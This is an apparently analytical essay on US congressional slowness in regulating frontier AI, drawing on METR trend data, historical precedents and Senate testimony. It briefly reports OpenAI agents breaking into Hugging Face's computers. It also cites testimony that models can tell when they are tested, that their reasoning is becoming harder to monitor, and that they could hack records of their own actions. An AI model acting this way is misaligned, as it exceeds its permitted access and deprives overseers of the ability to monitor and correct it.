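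Members of Congress trade votes across subjects and attach measures to must-pass bills, so Congress is less rigid than the model implies. The model also predicts that existing laws will be stable whether they are weak or strict, so a strict AI law, once passed, would be just as hard to repeal. But even if the text of an AI law stays the same, its practical effect will change, because each new AI system changes what the law leaves uncontrolled.

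The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why legislators tend to get more pressure from one side. People enjoy the benefits of a good law whether or not they campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Members of a small group have less reason to do so, since each has a lot at stake. If a safety rule were worth $1 billion a year to the American public and cost five frontier developers $500 million between them, each of 340 million residents would gain about $3 and each developer would lose $100 million. The rule would be worth having, but the developers would hire lobbyists and very few residents would write to their senator.

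Congress passed many consumer and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s, though Olson's logic alone would predict almost none. The political scientist James Q. Wilson credited such laws to "entrepreneurs", meaning politicians, journalists or campaigners who make a harm spread across many people vivid to the public, often after a scandal. AI developers also face some organised opponents with a lot to lose, including publishers and record companies.

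A government may also hold back from regulating AI because it fears a rival state. Bengio and colleagues say that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting similar ones. Even a mistaken belief about what other countries are doing can block a bill.

Game theory distinguishes two versions of this problem. If each country would rather race whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless someone can punish cheating. If each would slow down as long as the other did, they mainly need a way to check on each other. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that almost any lasting restraint on AI requires such checks, and cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted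 intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Fear of a rival is a much better argument against pausing training than against requiring developers to report accidents, which would barely slow them down.

### The arithmetic of delay

Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

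METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a 50% chance of success, gives a rough measure of how much AI could advance while legislators consider a bill. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows 64-fold during a bill that takes a full two-year Congress to pass. If it doubles every 7 months, it grows about 11-fold. During the nine months that California needed for Senate Bill 53, it would grow about fivefold at the faster rate and a little over twofold at the slower one.

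The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which covered models released since 2019. The four-month figure fits more recent models. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend, with results that depend heavily on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time (METR's interval) | Growth over 24 months (range implied by the interval) |
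|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 13-fold (10 to 23) |
| 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 48-fold (23 to 113) |
| 2024 | 89 days (none given) | about 300-fold |

The first row gives 13-fold instead of 11 because it uses the exact figure of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The interval in that row comes from the original set of tasks. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks alone, since the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

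ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger outside METR, checked the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but the check did not test for this bias.

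Some doublings are also harder for AI than others. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

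Extrapolating far ahead is riskier still. A 64-fold increase on the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 would be 768 hours, or about four and a half months of full-time work. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warned against reading much into horizons that long, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR's newer tests support that caution. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

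Progress on real work looks slower but still substantial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures suggest that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, well below the length the best models can handle on METR's tidier tasks.

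None of this measures danger. Rewriting an old payroll program is a long task but can be harmless, while answering a question about how to culture a pathogen is short and can be dangerous. Horizons also vary by subject. In the METR note, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. The reliability needed also depends on the user. A hospital may need a system that is right 98% of the time, while a hacker who can try a hundred targets may need only 5%. So a 64-fold rise in task length doesn't mean a 64-fold rise in risk, and a small rise could still take a model past an important risk threshold.

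The rate at which a legal threshold goes out of date is more useful to lawmakers. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over 24 months, it would fall by a factor of between 9 and 3,600, so a model as capable as one that now needs 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would need between about 10^25 and 3 × 10^22. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that a threshold based on training does not capture this.

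How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed threshold will probably keep covering the most capable models of the day for some time, because leading developers keep using more computing power. But if lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, a fixed threshold starts to miss some of them almost as soon as it is set.

### When delay cannot be made up

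A late law can still work if it can undo what happened in the meantime. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examines which developments would prevent this. He assumes that governments might one day want to stop the most dangerous AI training, and would do so by capping the computing power used in training, moving AI chips into monitored data centres and inspecting one another. He lists 15 ways, in four groups, that this could become much harder or impossible.

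| Group | Examples | Rated almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to track; someone defeats the monitoring | None of 3 |
| Training thresholds | Training spreads across small sites; better algorithms need fewer chips | 2 of 4: algorithmic progress; new methods and longer computing at the answering stage |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains such a model, or its weights leak | All 3: development, release, and release of a model that can run and copy itself |
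| Politics | The economy comes to depend on AI; companies lobby; states refuse inspection | None of 5 |

The ratings for dangerous models reflect how easily software can be copied. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the largest openly published models, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove this to a rival state. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards.

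He also argues that nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. His suggestions include tracking chips, restricting the spread of chip-making equipment and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents.

The strongest part of the argument is that a government can lift a reporting rule that proves unnecessary but can't recall a published model. The ratings, though, are one researcher's judgments and come without probabilities or a timetable. Some of the proposed measures would also have political drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' chip purchases and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track but give a few very large companies more power, which would make it harder for their overseers to stay independent.

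None of the nearly irreversible pathways are in the politics group, and Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible. If he is right, a legislature too divided to act this year may still recover the will to act later, when it may no longer have the means.

### Drugs, atoms and personal data

Congress has strengthened American drug law after disasters. A 1906 federal law punished false labelling but did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled for years as drug makers and advertisers opposed it. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. It had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The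 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had grounds to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The pattern recurred with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and by the summer of 1962 other senators had greatly weakened his bill. Then the press reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly demanding more evidence. Within months, Congress passed a much stronger bill. Its main addition was to require drug companies to prove that their drugs work, although the problem with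 thalidomide was its safety.

Both times, a senator had introduced a bill before the public knew of the disaster, and the disaster made the bill much harder to oppose. Wilson's entrepreneurs succeed in this way. Tsebelis's model can also accommodate this, since a veto player who comes to find current law intolerable will accept a wider range of changes. An earlier law also helped in the thalidomide case. Kelsey could demand evidence because Congress had given the FDA that power in 1938.

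FDA inspectors tracked down nearly all of the roughly 240 gallons of Massengill's elixir and pulled the remaining stock from shelves, but they could not do the same with an AI model that thousands of people had downloaded.

Congress was much quicker with nuclear technology. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act gave a new civilian commission control of fissile material and the plants that made it. It came after the disaster of the bombings, which killed well over 100,000 people, but three years before the first Soviet test and before anyone had built a nuclear power station.

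The explanations for slow lawmaking mostly did not apply to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The government had developed the technology itself, so there was hardly any private industry to resist regulation, and everyone knew what the weapon could do. Fear of a rival encouraged strict control at home, whereas today it is more often used as an argument against such control. Congress still made mistakes. The act cut off nuclear cooperation with the British, who had helped to build the bomb and went on to make their own. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate it, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974 partly because of that conflict.

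Of the past cases, privacy should worry advocates of AI legislation most. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000. Congress has passed laws on particular kinds of data, such as health records, but no general law on what companies may do with personal information. It did not pass one after hackers stole data on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never took it up.

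Members disagreed about whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Businesses wanted a federal ceiling on state protections, but many Californians in Congress would not accept one that weakened their state's stricter law. Each person's loss was also small and hard to trace to a particular company, as in the situation Olson described. Congress moved faster when the harm could affect its own members. It passed a law protecting video rental records about a year after a newspaper published a list of the videos that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented.

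Legislatures do sometimes act before a disaster. Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests in 2008, when few cases of such discrimination had been documented. Only one member of either chamber voted against the final bill, but it passed 13 years after the first version was introduced. Britain's parliament set up a licensing authority for embryo research in 1990, six years after an expert committee recommended one.

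These cases suggest that legislatures act early when they can easily imagine the harm and the law would hurt few established businesses. They act after a disaster when victims are identifiable and a bill is ready. They may not act at all when harm is spread thinly and the veto players disagree about details. An AI-assisted attack that killed people would probably resemble the drug cases, while gradual damage to privacy or to people's control over decisions would look more like the failure to pass a privacy law.

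A handful of famous cases can't show how likely any of these outcomes is. People remember disasters that led to laws better than those that didn't, and warnings that legislators heeded are easy to miss because the harm never happened. The politics also differed. Roosevelt and Kennedy signed the two drug laws when their party held large majorities in both chambers. Analogies also can't establish whether frontier AI is more like a drug, a bomb or a database, which is much of what people disagree about.

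### Laws that can keep up

The most common solution proposed for the pacing problem is for legislatures to set goals and delegate the details to agencies. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards that protect public health and to review them every five years.

Delegation shifts the delay from Congress to agencies, which are also slow. The Supreme Court has also made broad delegation less secure. In 2022 it ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress would therefore have to spell out the powers it was granting, which requires more of the agreement it struggles to reach.

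Adjustable thresholds are a narrower version of the same idea. California's annual review can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature must still pass. Letting the agency change the threshold itself, within limits set by statute, would be faster but would reduce democratic control somewhat.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This guards against the early mistakes that worried Collingridge, but it also makes the law easier to end. In Tsebelis's terms, opponents of an ordinary law need every veto player's consent to repeal it, whereas opponents of a law with a sunset clause need only one veto player to block renewal. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, expired when Congress did not renew it. A clause that required a review but kept the law in force until Congress replaced it would avoid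 this problem.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, think that people who describe a race between law and technology usually measure the wrong thing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, which is slower, and from adoption by organisations, which is slower still. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in the same way, legislators can watch problems emerge and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic controls could concentrate power, and prefer making society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

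Some evidence supports them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Within OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

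But Bengio and colleagues also say that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. And slow adoption offers little protection where one user can do the damage, as in a cyberattack, or where the developer is the fastest adopter. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up in the company's progress. Legislators probably have time to work out rules for AI in hospitals, schools and hiring, where institutions change slowly, but they have much less time to write rules for what developers do before releasing a model.

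## What experts told Congress and what Congress took from it

Lawmakers who want to regulate what developers do before releasing a model need to know how developers build and test models. Much of what Congress has heard about this in public came from expert witnesses, so hearing transcripts are useful evidence of what members know. They record what members heard and asked, and sometimes what they got wrong, but not what they learned in private. A senator who asks a naive question may also be asking it for the benefit of voters watching.

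### What witnesses asked for in 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law began a series of hearings on AI on 16 May 2023. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. He said the hearings were "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

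The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, drew the clearest answers with a blunt question. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI, that this might not stop Congress from regulating it harmfully, and that a "berserk wing" of the field might use it to kill everyone. He then asked each of them to propose, in plain English, two or three rules.

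Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to be tested before release for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers, and independent experts to check that they had passed. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of new drugs, and for an agency that would monitor products afterwards and could recall them. He also wanted public money for safety research. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess the effects of those uses and disclose what data they had trained their systems on.

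These requests were specific enough to start drafting a law. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed Altman on how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold of computing power, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. California chose a computing threshold two years later, with a similar warning about the need to revise it.

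Other exchanges were less reassuring. Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. The format also left little time for answers. Each senator had seven minutes, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, left Altman one minute to explain how AI might change warfare.

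Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job but would gladly recommend people. The exchange was friendly, but a senator was asking the head of a company to help staff its own regulator, which could undermine the agency's independence.

The idea of an agency was popular. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who supported one at the hearing: Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, later wrote AI legislation together. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill more than three years later.

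The subcommittee's second hearing, in July 2023, dealt more directly with catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within two or three years AI might give many more people the knowledge needed to carry out a large biological attack. He asked for mandatory testing and auditing of powerful new models, tighter security for the supply of AI chips, and funding for research on measuring what models can do.

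Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, told senators that AI as capable as people might be only years or decades away, much sooner than he used to think. He asked for licensing, liability for harm, international coordination, and research on defences against AI that escapes human control. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted people to have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. He also asked for recalls of systems that break the rules, and for a shut-off mechanism that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. No federal law required such a mechanism in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

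### Leach's study of six hearings

The most detailed study of what senators took from these sessions is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), by a critic of the industry. It analyses all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She also noted which ideas about AI the participants seemed to share.

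Leach says that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Her figures are inconsistent: she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives in the text but lists 21 people in the appendix. She labels eight of those 21 (38%) as industry alone. Including the three she labels as both industry and research brings the total to 11 (52%), and including two former insiders brings it to 13 (62%). Three others represented publishers and broadcasters, whose interests often conflict with those of AI companies. The technology industry was the largest group, but whether it was a majority depends on how one classifies people like Marcus and Bengio.

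The labels are also a poor guide to what people said. Marcus told the senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us" and asked why anyone should. Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Most of the witnesses at the last hearing, in September 2024, were former insiders with complaints about the companies they had left. However, the list includes no trade union or consumer group, which supports Leach's concern.

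Leach finds three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated. One is that AI will bring vast benefits. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote of "tremendous possibilities for humanity", and Russell, who is not from the industry, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach observes that senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman had said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but in July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

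Another idea is that AI is inevitable. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Booker had used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen, because AI was in a gold rush. The last idea, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies must stay ahead so that AI reflects American values instead of China's. She argues that together these ideas make strict rules look impossible or unpatriotic.

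Her examples are real, but some look different in context. She quotes Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential but stops just before he calls its danger "profound, as well". He was giving an opening statement before any witness had spoken, so he can't have picked up the idea from that day's testimony. When Booker said nobody could put the genie back, Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as self-improving machines, and that people might choose not to build them. Blumenthal described a gold rush without enough law enforcers, which is an argument for regulation.

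Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the power of AI companies. But Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a developer out of business by removing its licence. It is reasonable to suspect that Altman favours licensing because large companies can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't, but that wouldn't make his proposal weak.

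Leach's method explains some of this, because she set out to find ideas that serve the industry's view of the public interest. She gives examples of these ideas but doesn't count how often senators voiced them or the opposite. She describes no second coder, so we don't know whether another reader would have found the same themes. Her study shows that several senators spoke about AI's future in terms close to the companies' own, but it can't show that those terms are why Congress passed so little.

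### How Altman's position moved

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed heavy regulation, asked what would happen if the United States required government approval before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He now wanted a single, light-touch federal framework, and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

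The two positions do not flatly contradict each other. In 2023 Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that licensing was for much more powerful future systems, not the models of the day. But models had become far more capable by 2025, so his own argument should have made licensing more attractive. The politics had also changed, with Republicans now in control of the Senate and the White House, and Cruz asked a leading question.

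Altman's emphasis shifted again in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that when Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down, Altman agreed with him. People can reasonably change their minds about a fast-moving technology, but a legislature that relies on company heads to understand the risks will get advice that changes with the companies' commercial and political circumstances.

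### The warnings of September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, some members looked elsewhere for advice. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, arranged a private briefing for 16 September 2026, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the incident. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

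Asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he said this during the briefing, while a South Korean broadcaster's report, SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), has him saying it afterwards. Both rely on NBC News. Because the event was a briefing rather than a hearing, there is no transcript or sworn testimony to settle which is right. Hinton's reason was that AI had begun to design better AI, which he expected to get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl". Hinton understands the technology and his warning is serious, but the reports give no calculation behind the one-year estimate.

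Sanders invited members of both parties, but SBS reported that almost everyone who came was a Democrat and that Kennedy was the only Republican. Kennedy said afterwards that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, testified in public to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to automate AI research, and guessed that they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they succeeded, people would depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing.

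He gave three reasons why developers might not notice that a system was pursuing goals they had not intended. First, models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report* had also warned. Second, developers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces as it works, but he thinks this is becoming less reliable. Third, models are becoming very good at hacking, which could let them alter the records of what they did.

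Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He then asked for a government limit on how much of their computing power the companies use for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

The second request is more drastic than anything Altman proposed in 2023, but it has the advantage of specifying a number. Kokotajlo also suggested checking whether the companies' measured progress towards automating research fell below its trend, to tell if they had really slowed down. Both checks would need inspectors with access to the companies' internal data. The inspectors would also have to decide what counts as research, since a company could use a model for its own experiments and call that a product.

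The table lists what these eight people asked for and what Congress had enacted. It stops at the elections of 3 November 2026 because the House left in mid-September to campaign. That week, the Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that none of the House proposals appeared close to becoming law.

| Witness | Warning | Measures requested | Federal law by the 2026 midterms |
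|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (2023) | The industry could do significant harm to the world | Licensing agency; tests for dangerous abilities; independent audits | None |
| Marcus (2023) | Persuasive lies on a huge scale; unreliable systems; careless companies | Safety review before release; agency with power to recall; research money | None requiring review or allowing recall |
| Montgomery (2023) | Bias, misuse and misleading content | Rules for high-risk uses; impact assessments; disclosure | No general law; a 2025 act covers intimate deepfakes |
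| Amodei (2023) | Far more people able to carry out biological attacks | Mandatory testing and audits; chip security; money for measurement | None on testing; chip export controls rest on an older law |
| Bengio (2023) | Loss of control over AI as capable as people | Licensing; liability; international coordination; safety research | None on licensing or liability |
| Russell (2023) | Loss of control over AI more capable than people | Shut-off mechanism; recalls; right to know one is dealing with a machine | None |
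| Hinton (2026) | AI that designs better AI will get out of control | Safeguards within about a year; slower development | None |
| Kokotajlo (2026) | Automated research could conceal failures until too late | Transparency; less computing power for AI research | None |

The last column covers only statutes, so it leaves out bills and executive action. One bill before the House would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, which is close to Altman's third request, and another would require the sort of shut-off mechanism that Russell described. In August 2026, the executive branch introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. Its terms were still unclear in September, according to The Straits Times.

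### Where Congress gets its technical knowledge

Members of Congress also learn about AI outside hearings. In autumn 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed meetings with more than 150 participants in all. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer asked the attendees whether government should play a part in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

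A closed meeting can be more candid than a hearing, and the forums allowed hours for a subject that gets seven minutes per senator in committee. But the public could not see who had persuaded whom, and at the first forum senators could submit questions only in writing. Hawley stayed away and complained that Congress was taking private advice from monopolists. In May 2024 the four organisers published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development. The participants had agreed that there should be rules, but the organisers mostly asked committees to consider various ideas for them.

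Members depend on their staff from day to day. Committee staff choose witnesses, draft questions and write much of the text of bills. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House cut its committees' staff by about a third. Congress's two main support agencies have also shrunk. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and writes neutral background reports, had about 850 employees in 1979 and about 600 in 2015. Over the same period, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, shrank from about 5,300 employees to about 3,000.

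Headcounts are a poor measure of skill, and software now does some of what clerks did in 1979. But in a 2017 survey of senior congressional aides by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit, 83% thought it very important that staff have adequate knowledge and skills, and only 15% were very satisfied that they did. The survey was small and predates the boom in AI.

Until 1995 Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board, and it published about 750 reports. Its staff set out the options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, which concluded that President Reagan's proposed space-based shield had little prospect of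 stopping a full Soviet missile attack. Such work could be unwelcome to the party in power. Critics also said the office was slow and duplicated the work of others. Congress stopped funding it as part of a cut to its own budget, saving about $20 million a year.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million for this, but the Senate did not agree. The GAO set up a science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. Outside donors also pay for fellowships that place engineers and scientists in congressional offices. These fellowships help, but a congressional office that depends on donors for its expertise has to consider what the donors want.

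A revived office would be quite independent, and its board could subpoena documents, which METR cannot do. It would have more trouble working quickly. The original office often took more than a year to complete a full assessment, and by then the AI models it described would be out of date. A revived office would be better suited to lasting questions, such as how to design an audit, than to judging a particular release.

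Congress can instead leave the technical work to an expert regulator, as Altman and Marcus proposed. Graham wanted one that was "more nimble and smarter than Congress". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls the problem with this a "capability-accountability trap". Government needs experts to deal with complex technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for Congress, courts and voters to tell whether it is acting in the public interest. The procedures that slow agencies down are partly meant to solve this problem, but they don't necessarily make decisions easier to understand. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years and involved 700,000 public comments.

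Congress also now has fewer kinds of regulator to choose from. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. A licensing agency like the one Altman described would probably be under closer White House control than senators assumed in 2023.

Caputo suggests that AI could ease the trap by helping Congress search an agency's records and find the assumptions behind a decision. That could help a small committee staff. But the best tools would probably come from the companies Congress was trying to oversee, and staff would still need enough expertise to notice when a summary was wrong. The tools also wouldn't reveal anything a developer had not disclosed to the agency.

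### When experts disagree

Legislators who doubt their own knowledge look for agreement among experts, but in May 2023 their three witnesses did not all agree on whether AI needed its own agency. When Graham asked them, Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could deal with AI in their own fields. Graham replied that he couldn't understand how anyone could say that about "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

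A senator who opposed a new agency could now cite IBM, but the disagreement was smaller than it sounded. Montgomery told Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, that existing regulators lacked resources and some of the powers they needed, and she later agreed with Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. She objected partly because setting one up would delay action on present harms, so her testimony was not a case for doing nothing.

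Experts also disagreed about timing, which matters more to whether Congress should wait. Marcus suggested, loosely, that AI able to match people across the board might be 50 years away. Bengio thought it might be much closer, and by 2026 Kokotajlo and Hinton were talking about a few years or less. Congress has time to learn more before it legislates if Marcus is right, but waiting even another two-year Congress is too long if Hinton is. Legislators can't settle this disagreement by hearing more witnesses, and the Senate's procedures favour waiting. Durbin told the 2023 hearing that Congress was "not designed" for rapid change and that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

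In 2023, Kennedy had worried that Congress would regulate what it did not understand. On the day of Hinton's briefing, he asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models sold in the United States. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

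Paul's question about doctors was a good one, but it was a drafting question that a committee could have answered by defining which models the bill covered. Kennedy's shortcut skipped the committee stage, where members normally do that work. Paul's study might also be worthwhile if it had a deadline and the power to obtain company records. Without them, it would probably just repeat the same disagreements.

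Disagreement among experts also can't explain all of Congress's inaction, because they agreed on some points. In 2023 Altman, Montgomery and Russell all told the subcommittee that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Requiring this disclosure would cost little, and the case for it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. No federal law required it by the 2026 midterms.

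## What became of the bills in Congress

Members of Congress turned many of the witnesses' requests into bills, but by early December 2026 no bill regulating how companies train or release frontier models had become law. Bill histories are good evidence of how fast Congress moved but poorer evidence of motive. They record when a proposal moved, where it stopped and how members voted, but a committee chair who never schedules a bill doesn't have to explain why.

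### Many bills, few laws

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, counted more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. This is less bad than it sounds, because only one or two in every hundred bills on any subject become law, so 150 would normally produce two or three. Members also introduce bills to establish themselves on a subject, with little hope of passing them.

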